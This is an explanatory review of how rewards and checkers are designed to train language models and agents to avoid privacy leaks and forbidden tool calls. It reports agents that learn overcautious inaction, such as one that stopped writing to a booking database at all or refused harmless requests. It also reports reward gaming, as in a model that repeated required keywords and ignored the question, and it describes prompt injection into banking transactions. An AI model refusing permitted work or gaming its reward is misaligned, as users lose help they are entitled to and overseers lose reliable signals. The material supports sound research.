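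This is good evidence that the models learned to withhold information, not just to avoid certain strings. But much remains to be done, as the trained Qwen models still leaked information in about a third of cases.

Lan also tested Qwen2.5-7B on ConfAIde, an older privacy benchmark in which the model has to summarize a meeting without revealing a secret. The share of summaries that leaked the secret fell from 80% to 30%, and the share that omitted necessary information rose from 10% to 15%. There are only 20 such cases, so the increase in omissions comes from one additional summary.

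Developers can shift the balance between disclosing and withholding by giving required and restricted keywords different weights in the reward. If required keywords have a weight of 1 and restricted ones 0.25, an answer that shares everything earns 0.75, more than a discreet answer that omits one of three required details. With the weights reversed, an answer with every required detail and one of two possible leaks earns −0.25, less than saying nothing would earn. Qwen2.5-7B's behavior changed less than these examples might suggest, because a perfect answer still earns the most under either weighting. Its leakage on PrivacyLens was 38.5% with the first weighting and 32.3% with the second, and its helpfulness was 2.12 and 2.01, respectively.

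PrivacyLens has its own faults, such as counting a disclosure the user asked for as a leak. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to send a fertility clinic the details it needs for a consultation. The benchmark's list of sensitive items includes the dates she is available, her questions for the doctor and her partner's relevant medical history. A small language model drafted these lists, though Shao and colleagues checked them by hand.

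### Where keywords fail

Tamber and colleagues also examined all 729 of Lan's examples. In 28 of them, the same value is both required and restricted, and in another nine, a keyword on one list is part of a keyword on the other. A hotel booking, for instance, lists "250 attendees" as a detail both to share and to withhold. With three required and two restricted keywords, a message that gives the number would earn 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, while a message that omits it would earn 2/3. The reward trains the model to leave out a number the hotel needs.

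About a tenth of the restricted keywords have four characters or fewer, such as "john" or "202", and may cause false rejections by turning up in unrelated text. Longer keywords can cause them too. In Sophia Morgan's example, she asks to book a table for her "private event", but "private" is a restricted keyword taken from an old chat about the event, so a message that repeats her own words wrongly loses credit.

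The checker can make errors in both directions when the assistant paraphrases. If the assistant tells the restaurant that Sophia has trouble with her blood sugar, the checker finds no restricted keyword and wrongly gives full reward. If the assistant describes the party as "fourteen people", the checker gives no credit for the number, even though Sophia gets her table.

Lan calls the reward "simple and auditable but coarse", and its auditability is useful. Because the lists are public and the rule is one line long, Tamber and colleagues could count the contradictory examples, and a developer could delete all 37 in minutes. Paraphrases are harder to handle because no list covers every way of saying something.

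The formula also does not measure the quality of the message. An answer containing only the three required keywords would score 1. Lan does not report this happening, and the helpfulness scores suggest that it did not, but it has happened with a closely related reward.

### Constraints on wording

Some instructions are about the words themselves, such as "use the word 'interview' at least five times" or "answer in under 100 words". A program can check these exactly because the wording itself is what they require. Instructions that require a particular word are a useful comparison because no paraphrase would satisfy them, so keyword matching can't miss a valid one.

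In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) extended the constraint training of Tülu 3. They added 29 types of constraint to the 25 in IFEval, the standard test, and put several constraints in each training prompt. Each constraint the answer satisfied added to the reward. They wrote another 58 types for evaluation, which make up the IFBench test.

Training an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model with GRPO raised its IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. But its score on AlpacaEval 2, which measures the general quality of answers, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Its mathematics and general knowledge scores fell by only one to two points, so the training mostly harmed its answers to open-ended requests.

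In one extreme case, the prompt asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, and required at least 972 words, certain keywords and several highlighted passages. The model repeated the keywords in bold and never addressed the pricing question. The checker correctly verified each constraint, but the reward did not depend on whether the model answered the question.

Pyatkin and colleagues then added a learned reward model that scores answers for general quality. If V is the reward from the constraints and S is the quality score, the final reward is

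- V + 1, if V is positive and S is above 7
- V − 0.5, if V is positive and S is 7 or lower
- V, if V is zero or negative

So an answer has to satisfy at least one constraint before its quality counts. The mixed reward brought AlpacaEval back to 31.6, but IFEval fell to 86.1 and IFBench to 30. It kept less than half of the gain over the starting model on IFEval and about a quarter on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues present it as a good balance, which is fair for a general chatbot, but most of the improvement on unfamiliar constraints disappeared.

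### Learning the reward from human judgments

Researchers can ask people to judge privacy instead of relying on a keyword list. Tamber and colleagues generated 1,350 scenarios in which agents had access to tools and stored memories, and collected 3,516 judgments from 599 people. In one scenario, an aid worker asks the agent to email a logistics officer the households that need extra rations, with family sizes and registration numbers. One candidate email contains only those details, and the other adds the children's malnutrition measurements. An annotator marked the second as a leak, preferred the first and explained why.

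They turned these judgments into rewards in two ways. One used a grader that reads the human comments on two reference answers to the same prompt before it scores the model's new answers. The other trained a reward model on the annotators' preferences and leak labels, so that it could score answers without the comments. Both compare answers in pairs, on a scale from −2 to +2. With four rollouts per prompt, a rollout's reward is its average margin over the other three, so a rollout that beats them by 2, 1 and 0 gets a reward of 1.

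To stop the model from avoiding leaks by writing almost nothing, Tamber and colleagues added a programmed rule that subtracts up to four points from answers shorter than half the average length of the reference answers.

They compared both rewards with CI-RL on 200 new scenarios. Each cell gives the percentage of answers that leaked, the percentage that omitted something the task needed, and the percentage that did neither:

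| Reward | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Nemotron-3-Nano-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 63.0 / 49.4 / 18.9 | 74.6 / 41.2 / 13.3 | 56.1 / 53.4 / 19.1 |
| CI-RL keywords | 45.2 / 54.4 / 24.1 | 42.9 / 54.2 / 25.7 | 38.3 / 61.5 / 21.9 |
| Trained reward model | 35.1 / 60.1 / 25.8 | 46.8 / 59.3 / 18.4 | 27.8 / 62.4 / 26.1 |
| Grader with human comments | 40.8 / 51.9 / 27.3 | 41.2 / 48.8 / 28.1 | 28.6 / 51.2 / 32.6 |

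The grader with human comments did best on all three models, but for the two Qwen models its lead over keywords was only 3.2 and 2.4 points, or about five or six answers in 200. The test also favored it, because the scenarios came from the same generator as its training data, while the CI-RL models had learned from Lan's emails and chats, which involve no tools. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the training data, as Tamber and colleagues acknowledge.

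On Lan's own test, most models shared more of the required details after training, but in these unfamiliar scenarios the keyword reward increased omissions in all three models. The trained reward model led to even more omissions, with the models it trained withholding needed information in about 60% of cases. Tamber and colleagues had left omissions out of its training because annotators flagged too few of them to learn from, so in effect it counted only leaks.

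Human judgments are also an imperfect standard. Pairs of annotators agreed 78.4% of the time on whether a message leaked information. Their agreement on omissions was barely better than chance, partly because they saw only the two answers and not the full record the agent had read. Without the human comments, the small models used as graders performed close to chance, and training on their judgments made the agents worse.

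The gains carried over only partly to PrivacyLens. With human comments in the reward, Nemotron's leakage fell from 49.3% to 38.3%, but the Qwen models improved by little more than two points each. The Qwen models' helpfulness rose by more than 0.4 points, so they mostly learned to do the task better. On the 200 new scenarios, the best of the trained models avoided both leaks and omissions about a third of the time, while GPT-5.5 did so 63.2% of the time without any privacy training from Tamber and colleagues.

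## Rewarding permitted actions by software agents

An agent's messages don't show everything it does, so rewards for agents depend on the trace of its actions. The recipient of a payment is easier to check in a trace than in an email, because a payment call has a labelled field for the recipient and an account number can't be paraphrased. It is harder to determine whether the agent was allowed to pay that recipient at that moment.

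### From a written policy to a checker

Suppose a bank's written policy tells its assistant to pay only recipients the user named. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, present a compiler that turns such sentences into rules, which a program applies to each tool call before it runs. A rule for payments looks roughly like this:

| Part | Payment rule |
|---|---|
| Source clause | Pay only recipients the user named |
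| Tools | Send money; schedule a payment |
| Condition | The recipient appears in none of the user's messages |
| Type | Forbidden: block the call if the condition holds |

The other type of rule is a precondition, which blocks a call until its condition holds. When a fact is missing, a precondition blocks the call, whereas a prohibition lets it through. The compiler therefore defaults to preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorization.

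The program evaluates the condition on the facts known just before the call. It takes these facts only from the user's messages and from tool results, and it keeps the two sources separate. Suppose the user asks for a summary of recent transactions, and an attacker has hidden an instruction in one of the descriptions to send money to a certain account. Researchers call this prompt injection. If the assistant obeys, the account number is in a tool result but in none of the user's messages, so the rule blocks the payment. The rule still blocks it if the hidden text says the user has approved the transfer, or if the assistant repeats this, because neither statement came from the user.

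The banking rule that Yu and colleagues compiled is slightly looser, since it also allows payments to anyone in the account's transaction history. It still blocks a payment the user wanted when the user asks the assistant to pay a bill saved as a file, because the account number appears only in the file. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the assistant diverted an injected payment to a payee already in the history, which the rule allows.

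To compile the written policy, a person first writes a list of conditions and a short program to evaluate each one. For each clause of the policy, a language model then proposes a condition from the list and the tools it should govern. The model does this five times, and the compiler keeps the proposals that appear in most attempts.

Many proposed rules were unusable without changes. A clause about authenticating the user before any action became a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that perform authentication. Another rule required the user's confirmation before the agent could check a flight's status. The compiler catches such mistakes by comparing each rule with the list of tools and the arguments they accept. It repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed rules for an airline's policy and 13% for a retailer's.

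This comparison can't detect a rule that works but misstates the policy. A phone company's policy required checking that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiled rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they are appropriate. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying recorded conversations in which the agent had completed its task. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in those conversations.

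Some clauses cannot be written as deterministic checks. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) coded 16 of 20 airline-booking rules this way, but the other four needed judgment about meaning.

A gate is a checker that blocks calls while the agent works. In a simulation of airline customer service, a compiled gate cut the share of database-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6%. But a gate doesn't change the model, so the model keeps attempting forbidden calls.

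### Training on the checker's verdicts

Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, used the compiled rules to train the agent they had guarded. For each rollout, let u be 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 otherwise, and let v be the number of calls the checker would have blocked. The score is

r = u − λv

where λ is the cost of one forbidden call. With λ = 1, a completed task scores 1 if the agent made no forbidden call, 0 if it made one and −1 if it made two. With λ = 0.5, completing the task by means of one forbidden payment scores 0.5, which beats complying and failing, so the penalty works as a price.

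Yu used this score to sort stored rollouts, not as an online reward as in GRPO. Sorting depended only on whether a rollout had any violations, so λ never needed a value. In the first stage, Yu trained the model to imitate 158 of its own rollouts that had completed the task without a forbidden call. The second stage used 113 pairs of rollouts. Both rollouts in a pair were on the same task, but one was a compliant success and the other contained a forbidden call. The rejected rollout ended right after the turn with the forbidden call, which attributed the rejection to that action.

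The model learned from the pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no reward model. For each pair, training reduces

log(1 + e^(−βΔ))

where Δ is the change in the log-probability of the preferred rollout since the start of the stage, minus the change for the rejected one, and β is a constant, here 0.1. Training can lower this quantity by making the good rollout more likely or the bad one less likely. Nothing in the formula confines the second effect to the circumstances in which the call was forbidden.

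The model was Qwen3-8B, and the tasks came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants prompt injections in simulated banking, travel and office work. Yu held back 30% of the user tasks for testing. To find out what the checker contributed, Yu also trained models on pairs with other kinds of negative example. The table shows the share of those negatives that contained a forbidden call and, for the test runs, the percentage with at least one forbidden call, the percentage in which the attack succeeded and the percentage in which the agent completed its task:

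| Negative examples | Negatives with a forbidden call | Forbidden call | Attack succeeded | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 37.2 | 12.4 | 35.5 |
| None (imitation stage only) | – | 28.8 | 5.5 | 40.2 |
| Failures without a violation | 0% | 31.9 | 6.5 | 41.0 |
| Successful attacks | 54% | 22.0 | 0.4 | 40.2 |
| Any failures | 55% | 20.2 | 1.2 | 45.1 |
| Rollouts the checker rejected | 100% | 10.3 | 0.5 | 39.9 |

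The trained model made fewer forbidden calls when more of the negatives broke a rule. Preference training on ordinary failures did not improve compliance. That control had only 73 pairs, but the number of pairs doesn't explain the gap, since 73 of the checker's pairs reduced violations to 6.2% in one run and even 28 reduced them to 17.3%. Where the rejected rollouts end may also matter. Ending them at a random turn left 16.9% of test runs with a forbidden call, compared with 9.2% in the matching run, though the difference could be chance.

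Training on negative examples labelled by attack success prevented attacks as well as using the compiled policy did, so a developer who cares only about attacks would gain little from the policy. The checker helped with forbidden calls that did not achieve the attacker's goal, which attack-success labels miss.

There are reasons for caution about the size of the effect. The test covered only 23 user tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap between the checker's negatives and the violation-free ones runs from 11 to 45 points. The rules that selected the training pairs also measured the violations, so the results can't reveal errors in the rules. And checker-labelled negatives do not always help. *Small agents should know what their tools do*, which trained small models to confirm risky actions, found no improvement over imitating the same good examples. (The full reference is *Small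 agents should know what their tools do* (2026).)

When Yu put the gate back in front of the trained model, the gate intervened in 8.8% of runs, compared with 39.2% before training. Yu recommends keeping the gate because the trained model still attempts some forbidden calls.

### Unfamiliar attacks, tasks and tools

Forbidden calls also fell, from 37.7% to 11.0% of runs, when the injected instructions followed a template that had not appeared in training. In a harder test, a model trained only on banking and travel tasks made forbidden calls in 16.7% of office runs, compared with 34.8% before training and 14.1% when training included office tasks. It also completed more tasks than the untrained model.

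Most of that gain came from tools the office shares with the travel tasks. The share of runs with a forbidden email fell from 16.1% to zero, and the share with a forbidden calendar event fell from 22.6% to 8.3%. Among the tools unique to the office, forbidden email deletions fell to zero, but forbidden file deletions rose from 3.9% to 8.3%. The travel and office rules are also much the same, since both forbid acting on a target the user did not name. Yu therefore claims "measurable transfer, not general policy semantics", which seems right.

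The models in *Small agents should know what their tools do* learned to ask for confirmation before risky calls, but they tied the habit to the names of the tools in training and lost much of it on tools they had not seen. One of the paper's remedies is to include each tool's effects in the description the model reads, so that the model can rely on more than the name.

### Rules about order and occurrence

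The payment rule concerns a single call. Many procedures instead require actions to happen in a certain order. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write such rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. It has an operator G, meaning "at every point from now on", and an operator F, meaning "at some point from now on". The formula

G(payment → F receipt)

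therefore requires that a receipt eventually follow every payment. Rules can also range over data, for example by requiring that the agent write back every file it reads. A program decides whether a finished trace satisfies each formula.

In AgentLTL, the rule Before(confirm, pay) compares only the first call to each tool, so a single confirmation would cover any number of later payments. To prevent this, the formula would need to match individual payments to individual confirmations. NOMOS instead uses up the user's confirmation as soon as the agent acts on it, so even retrying a failed payment needs a new one.

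Rules also differ in when a program can detect a violation. A payment before confirmation is a violation as soon as the agent attempts it, so a gate can stop it. A missing receipt is a violation only once the run has ended, because the agent could still send one before then. A training reward can cover both because the program computes it after the run.

These rules provide information that the final answer does not. Before any training, Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on procedures with prescribed steps. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94.4% of runs, but its traces often broke the prescribed order. Qwen3-Next-80B followed the procedures more closely but was right in only 43.3% of runs.

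### How averaging can hide a serious violation

To turn many verdicts into one number, Elkoussy and Perez give each rule a weight and compute

C = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all rules)

They set the weights by type of rule. Keeping the overall sequence has a weight of 4, for example, while using an argument given in the prompt has a weight of 1.5. The table applies their weights to an invented payment procedure with one rule of each type, and compares a rollout that pays a stranger with one that makes the correct payment after doing two harmless lookups in the wrong order.

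| Rule | Weight | Pays a stranger | Wrong order of lookups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the balance is sufficient, otherwise decline | 2.0 | kept | kept |
| Pay the recipient the user named | 1.5 | broken | kept |
| Make all calls in the prescribed sequence | 4.0 | kept | broken |
| Look up the balance before the exchange rate | 3.0 | kept | broken |
| Make exactly one payment | 3.0 | kept | kept |
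| Get every detail of the payment right | 1.0 | broken | kept |
| Weight of broken rules, out of 14.5 | | 2.5 | 7.0 |

Paying the stranger scores 1 − 2.5/14.5 = 0.83, and the correct payment scores 1 − 7/14.5 = 0.52. If GRPO compared just these two rollouts, their advantages would be +1 and −1, and training would make the agent more likely to send money to a stranger.

The full training reward in AgentLTL doesn't fix this. It is

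R = 0.5 C + 0.25 (answer score) + 0.25 e^(−d)

where d measures how far the trace departs from a model solution. A call with the wrong arguments adds 0.5 to d, and two calls in the wrong order add 2. The answer score is 1 if the answer is right and 0.1 if it is wrong but in the correct format. Even if the stranger's payment counts as a wrong answer and the other as a right one, the rewards are 0.59 and 0.54.

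The weights made sense for their original purpose. Elkoussy and Perez used tools that do arithmetic, where a wrong argument often results from an earlier mistake, and a low weight keeps one mistake from ruining the score. But anyone who reuses the method for norms has to set the weights by how much harm a violation does.

A developer can also keep the most serious rules out of the averaged score and enforce them separately. *Learning What to Change* (2026), which trains educational agents, applies a hard gate to the reward using deterministic checks of the agent's workspace and workflow, so good work elsewhere can't make up for a failed check. It records the workspace after every tool call to catch harmful changes even if the agent later undoes them. The disadvantage of a strict gate is that every rollout may fail it early in training and receive the same score.

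### Results of training on procedures

Elkoussy and Perez used the combined reward R to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO. The 300 training prompts came from 15 short procedures with generic tools such as "tool_a". The model wrote 16 rollouts for each. The table gives the mean compliance score C and the percentage of correct answers before and after training:

| Test | Compliance | Correct answers |
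|---|---|---|
| Training procedures with new numbers | 0.56 → 0.85 | 4.8 → 67.5 |
| The same with extra steps added | 0.62 → 0.77 | 12.0 → 46.0 |
| Two procedures left out of training | 0.63 → 0.80 | 7.7 → 46.2 |
| Familiar procedures with new tool names | 0.65 → 0.77 | 23.1 → 61.5 |
| Full benchmark of longer procedures | 0.56 → 0.78 | 13.4 → 57.2 |

These large gains extend to procedures and tool names that were not in the training data. On the full benchmark, the model also needed only about 9 calls per run, down from about 50. The confirmation habit, by contrast, failed to carry over to unseen tools. An important difference is that AgentLTL's prompts spell out the procedure each time, so the model only had to get better at following written steps, while a confirmation habit has to work without such a reminder.

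The compliance score's contribution is harder to isolate, because the reward also depended on whether the answer was correct and how far the solution was from a reference solution. The distance term alone would teach a model a good deal about the right order of calls. The strongest claim of transfer, to benchmark procedures with no counterpart in training, is based on only one such procedure.

Results got worse on a small test with nested loops, where correct answers fell from six in seven to one in seven and compliance fell from 0.96 to 0.56. Elkoussy and Perez say the untrained model had passed almost vacuously, with very short traces that never carried out the loops. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the untrained model finding the exact number in six of seven cases, so training probably damaged a skill it already had.

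The tasks contain no actual norms, since calling the wrong arithmetic tool harms nobody. A program generated the rules from the model solutions, but in real use experts would have to write them.

### Penalties when every attempt fails

In GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all fail if the reward depends only on the outcome. Li and Shi (2026) observe in *RLVP* that agents attempting long tasks often fail every time but in different ways, some of which a program can distinguish.

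Suppose an agent tries four times to fix a bug and fails each time, and on the last attempt it also deletes a directory. The outcome rewards are all zero. Subtracting one point for the deletion changes them to 0, 0, 0 and −1. The mean is −0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the advantages are +0.58 for the first three attempts and −1.73 for the last. Training now makes the deletion less likely, even though no attempt fixed the bug.

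More generally, let the reward be R = O + βΦ, where O is the outcome, Φ is a score for the path the agent took and β is its weight. Within a group,

Var(R) = Var(O) + β² Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(O, Φ)

If every rollout in a group has the same outcome, the first and last terms are zero, and the model learns only from differences in the path. This includes groups in which every rollout succeeds but some do so by breaking a rule.

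Li and Shi apply each penalty only to the tokens of the action that broke the rule. They also reward the compliant alternative, such as reading a file before overwriting it, and normalize the path score separately from the outcome score.

The researchers tested a 4-billion-parameter model on TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and penalized destructive commands. Averaged over five training runs per method, the model committed 0.66 violations per attempt, compared with 3.71 when the reward depended only on the outcome. It also took about 13 productive actions per attempt instead of about 4, so it didn't avoid violations simply by doing less. It solved 9.7% of the tasks, compared with 12.2% for the outcome-only model, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. Both models solved too few tasks to tell how much the penalty would reduce the performance of a more capable agent.

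In a software-repair experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model fixed essentially no bugs within the training budget, with or without penalties and credits for the steps it took. With the outcome reward alone, its behavior did not change, staying at about 1.5 productive actions per attempt throughout training. With the penalties and credits added, that number rose to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another. Part of this increase follows directly from the credits, which rewarded running tests and making edits. But the model also stopped repeating commands that had just failed, which the credits did not cover.

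Li and Shi write that penalties almost always provide a signal, because some rollouts in a group will include the bad action and others won't. This is true of common mistakes early in training, but not of rare violations, which don't appear in most groups.

### How agents learn to do nothing

Like the support agent that declines every refund, an agent that never pays anyone keeps the rule "pay only recipients the user named" perfectly.

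Elkoussy and Perez asked models where certain functions were defined in a codebase, and required every file or function named in an answer to appear in something the model had read. An answer of "I don't know" meets this requirement because it names no files or functions. A stricter prompt made more answers compliant, but for the two larger models most of the additional compliant answers were refusals.

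Training strengthens this tendency when the reward consists only of penalties. Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks each step, and penalized steps that caused an error. With no reward for finishing the proof, success fell to essentially zero in all three training runs, because a model that attempts nothing makes no errors. Adding credit for good steps fully restored success in one run but left the other two at zero. Li and Shi therefore recommend keeping the outcome reward as the main incentive and penalizing only specific bad actions. A penalty for lack of progress would again reward an agent for taking no steps.

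The wrong penalty can also cause inaction in customer service. On simulated airline tasks, general rules such as "confirm before calling" made the model stop making risky calls within a few rounds of training. Rules taken from the airline's policy avoided this, but did no better than the outcome reward alone. Over 20 rounds, the average task reward rose from 0.09 to 0.50 with the outcome reward alone, and from 0.10 to 0.35 with rules about which changes the airline permits. Li and Shi argue that the remaining difficulty was choosing the permitted change that the customer wanted, which no rule of this kind can specify.

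Yu's own airline test had a more extreme result. The tasks came from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a simulated customer asks for bookings, changes and refunds, and the benchmark judges success by comparing the final database with the correct one. A set of 16 handwritten rules served as the checker. After preference training, the model did not write to the database once in 60 conversations:

| Model | Tasks completed | Writes per conversation | Writes that broke a rule |
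|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.7% | 3.20 | 88.5% |
| Imitation of successful, mostly compliant runs | 40.0% | 0.78 | 46.8% |
| Preference training added | 31.7% | 0.00 | none made |

The last model could no longer change a booking or issue a refund. Without the column of database writes, it would look better than the untrained model, because it broke no rules and completed more tasks. It completed more because the correct response in some tasks is to leave the database unchanged.

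Yu attributes the collapse to how the benchmark defines success. A forbidden change usually leaves the database in the wrong state, which counts as a failure, so 95% to 99% of successful rollouts had no violations anyway. The verdicts added information only about the failed rollouts, where the forbidden calls mostly made the same kinds of changes that customers needed.

A similar loss occurred on AgentDojo's travel tasks, but gains on the office tasks kept the overall average up. On the travel tasks, forbidden calls fell from 45.2% of runs to zero and successful attacks from 26.2% to zero, but task completion fell from 33.3% to 16.7%. Two of the six travel tasks required the agent to create a calendar event. The untrained model completed 64.3% of its runs on those two tasks, and the trained model completed none, because it no longer created calendar events. When Yu repeated the experiment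 with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, forbidden calls fell from 37.3% to 10.2%, but task completion also fell, from 48.6% to 38.0%.

### Permitted and forbidden uses of the same action

To teach an agent when an action is permitted, training must include that action in both permitted and forbidden contexts. If every payment in the training data goes to a recipient the user did not name, the rule "never pay" fits the data as well as "pay only recipients the user named". The two rules differ only when the user has named a recipient, so the training has to include such cases and reward the agent for paying.

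The banking tasks show how easily examples of permitted actions can go missing. The only successful payments in the rollouts were for the bill saved as a file. The payment rule wrongly blocked them, so the checker labelled them as violations and the model saw no example of a permitted payment. After training, the number of payments that the rule allows fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 test runs. The model still used tools that no rule restricts, such as the one for creating files, at nearly the same rate. Yu suggests finding such errors before training by running the untrained model's rollouts through the checker.

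Examples of permitted actions can also be missing because the model never produces them. Li and Shi built a task in which the agent could change a protected file only after reading an access list and requesting permission. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but left the file unchanged. The untrained model never read the list, even when the prompt told it to, so it never earned credit for that step, and every method based on rewards alone ended with no successes. A single scripted demonstration raised the success rate on new cases to 100%. Developers may therefore have to demonstrate the permitted route before they can reward it.

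Even with both kinds of example, a model can stop taking permitted actions. Yu's rollouts included 25 permitted calendar events, but the model still stopped creating calendar events. Yu then limited the negative examples for each tool to twice the number of its permitted uses. This raised the overall share of completed tasks to 43.9%, but the agent still completed none of the travel tasks that required it to change something. DPO compares whole rollouts, up to the point where the rejected one ends, without identifying which circumstance would have made the call acceptable. This may be why the model made fewer permitted calls as well as fewer forbidden ones.

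Evaluations have to be designed to detect this problem. *AgentBoundary* (2026) reports completed tasks, unsafe behavior and over-refusal separately, so that a good result on one can't offset a bad result on another. It counts a failure as over-refusal only if the trace shows that the agent misjudged what was safe or permitted, which excludes failures caused by ordinary incompetence.

Yu tested the boundary more directly in 41 situations where the agent could use a restricted tool on either a permitted or a forbidden target. The untrained model chose the forbidden target 23 times and the permitted one 8 times, and made neither call in the other 10. After training, it never chose the forbidden target, chose the permitted one 10 times and made neither call 31 times. Training therefore replaced nearly all the forbidden calls with no call. The ten permitted calls were all payments or emails, and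 the model never reserved a hotel or created a calendar event, even for a target the user had named.

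## Rules that a second model interprets

Mishra and colleagues could not write code to check four of their 20 airline rules because those rules depended on what a message meant. Most rules about tone also depend on meaning. Suppose a developer wants a model to refuse requests for help with crimes without lecturing the user. A program could search refusals for words such as "reprehensible", but it would miss "I hoped you would know better than to ask". Developers give such rules to a grader, a second language model that reads the output and decides whether it satisfies the rule. The grader's mistakes also affect what the model in training learns.

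### From human raters to graders

In early work, people judged whether a model had broken a rule. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, trained Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, to follow 23 rules written in ordinary language. One rule forbids financial advice but allows answers to general questions about investment. Each participant received a rule, tried to get the chatbot to break it, and then reported whether it had. The researchers used these reports to train a rule reward model, which predicts whether a person would see a violation of a given rule. The training reward combined its predictions with those of separate models that predict which answers people prefer. After training, Sparrow broke the rule in 8% of conversations in which participants tried to make it do so.

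This approach needs a lot of human work. According to Mu and colleagues, Sparrow used more than 14,000 annotated conversations. Such data can become outdated when the rules change.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes what OpenAI called rule-based reward models. GPT-4 itself classified each output according to a written rubric, without labelled examples, and the classification determined an extra reward on some of the training prompts. The model being trained earned this reward for refusing requests for illicit advice and for not refusing requests known to be safe. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* states that the company has used rewards of this kind since GPT-4's launch.

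### OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards

The method Mu and colleagues describe starts from a written policy that assigns one of three responses to each type of request. The model should answer harmless requests, refuse requests for criminal advice briefly and neutrally, and decline requests about self-harm methods with an apology that acknowledges the user's distress.

The researchers broke these descriptions into propositions, which are true-or-false statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology", "expresses an inability to comply" and "contains judgmental language". They did this because language models are more accurate at answering narrow questions than at rating a response against a long policy. The written policy determines which combinations of propositions are ideal, acceptable or unacceptable for each type of request.

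For each proposition, the grader reads the prompt and the response and has to answer yes or no. The method uses the probability the grader gives to "yes", not the answer itself, so a doubtful case gets a number near 0.5. These probabilities are called features. If φᵢ is the value of feature i and wᵢ is its weight, the total reward is

R = (score from a helpfulness reward model) + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

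The helpfulness model is trained on ordinary human preference data that contains no unsafe requests. This data doesn't train it to score refusals higher, so the weighted sum has to be large enough to outweigh the helpfulness score.

Suppose a user asks for an email that would trick people into revealing their bank passwords. The table scores three responses on four features. All the numbers are invented.

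| | Apology | Refuses | Judgmental | Disallowed content | Sum from rules | Helpfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | +0.5 | +2 | −2 | −3 | | | |
| Polite refusal | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Scolding refusal | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| The email itself | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | −2.9 | 2.0 | −0.9 |

The fraudulent email would rank first if helpfulness were the only criterion. Adding the rules puts the polite refusal first and the email last, as the written policy requires.

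Mu and colleagues fitted the weights to data. For each training prompt, a model wrote four responses to order. If the prompt called for a refusal, these were one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one response with the forbidden content. For every pair in which one response should rank above the other, the fitting procedure reduces

max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better))

This expression is zero when the better response leads by at least one point, as it does for every pair in the table. If the helpfulness model had given the email 5 points instead of 2, the email's total would be 2.1, 0.4 below the polite refusal's. The expression would then equal 0.6, and fitting would change the weights to widen the gap. The real system has about 20 features for each type of response, so fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

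Hand-set weights worked less well. The strongest ones made a medium-sized model safer, but it refused 12.3% of harmless requests, compared with 6.3% with fitted weights. (These figures assume that two column headings in the appendix are swapped, as the main text implies.)

### Results and the size of the grader

Mu and colleagues compared three versions of a model about the size of GPT-4. One had only helpfulness training, one also learned from human safety ratings, and one used Rule Based Rewards. Researchers on the team judged the responses without knowing which model had written them:

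| Training | Responses without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, 2ab/(a + b), which is low if either is low. Rule Based Rewards scored higher than human ratings because the model trained with them refused far fewer harmless requests, although it was slightly less safe. Its lead over the helpfulness-only model is 1.3 points, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8, so it could be due to chance.

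This score is a weak measure of safety because it gives 95.8 to a model without safety training. A better comparison used Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, to judge responses to 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations. It rated 85.7% of responses safe for the helpfulness-only model, 95.2% for the model trained with Rule Based Rewards, and 98.8% for the model trained on human ratings. The rules made the model safer, though less so than human ratings did.

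Mu and colleagues also had to add refusals to the human ratings by hand before the ratings could serve as a baseline. The first model trained on the ratings refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation. Annotators had rated four responses to each prompt, but only a third of the harmless prompts had a refusal among the badly rated responses, so the reward model was trained on too few examples of wrongful refusals. With Rule Based Rewards, the grader penalizes a refusal of a harmless prompt whenever one occurs in training.

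People still labelled 518 responses so that the researchers could tune the grader's instructions. On these responses, the accuracy of the grader depended heavily on its size:

| Grader | Computing power used in training, relative to the largest | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 0.001% | 43.8% |
| Small | 0.1% | 68.1% |
| Medium | 0.5% | 74.8% |
| Large | 100% | 93.6% |

The smallest grader answered yes-or-no questions less accurately than chance. Models trained with small graders were still about as safe as those trained with large ones, but they refused more harmless requests. A developer who measured only safety would therefore not notice that the grader was poor.

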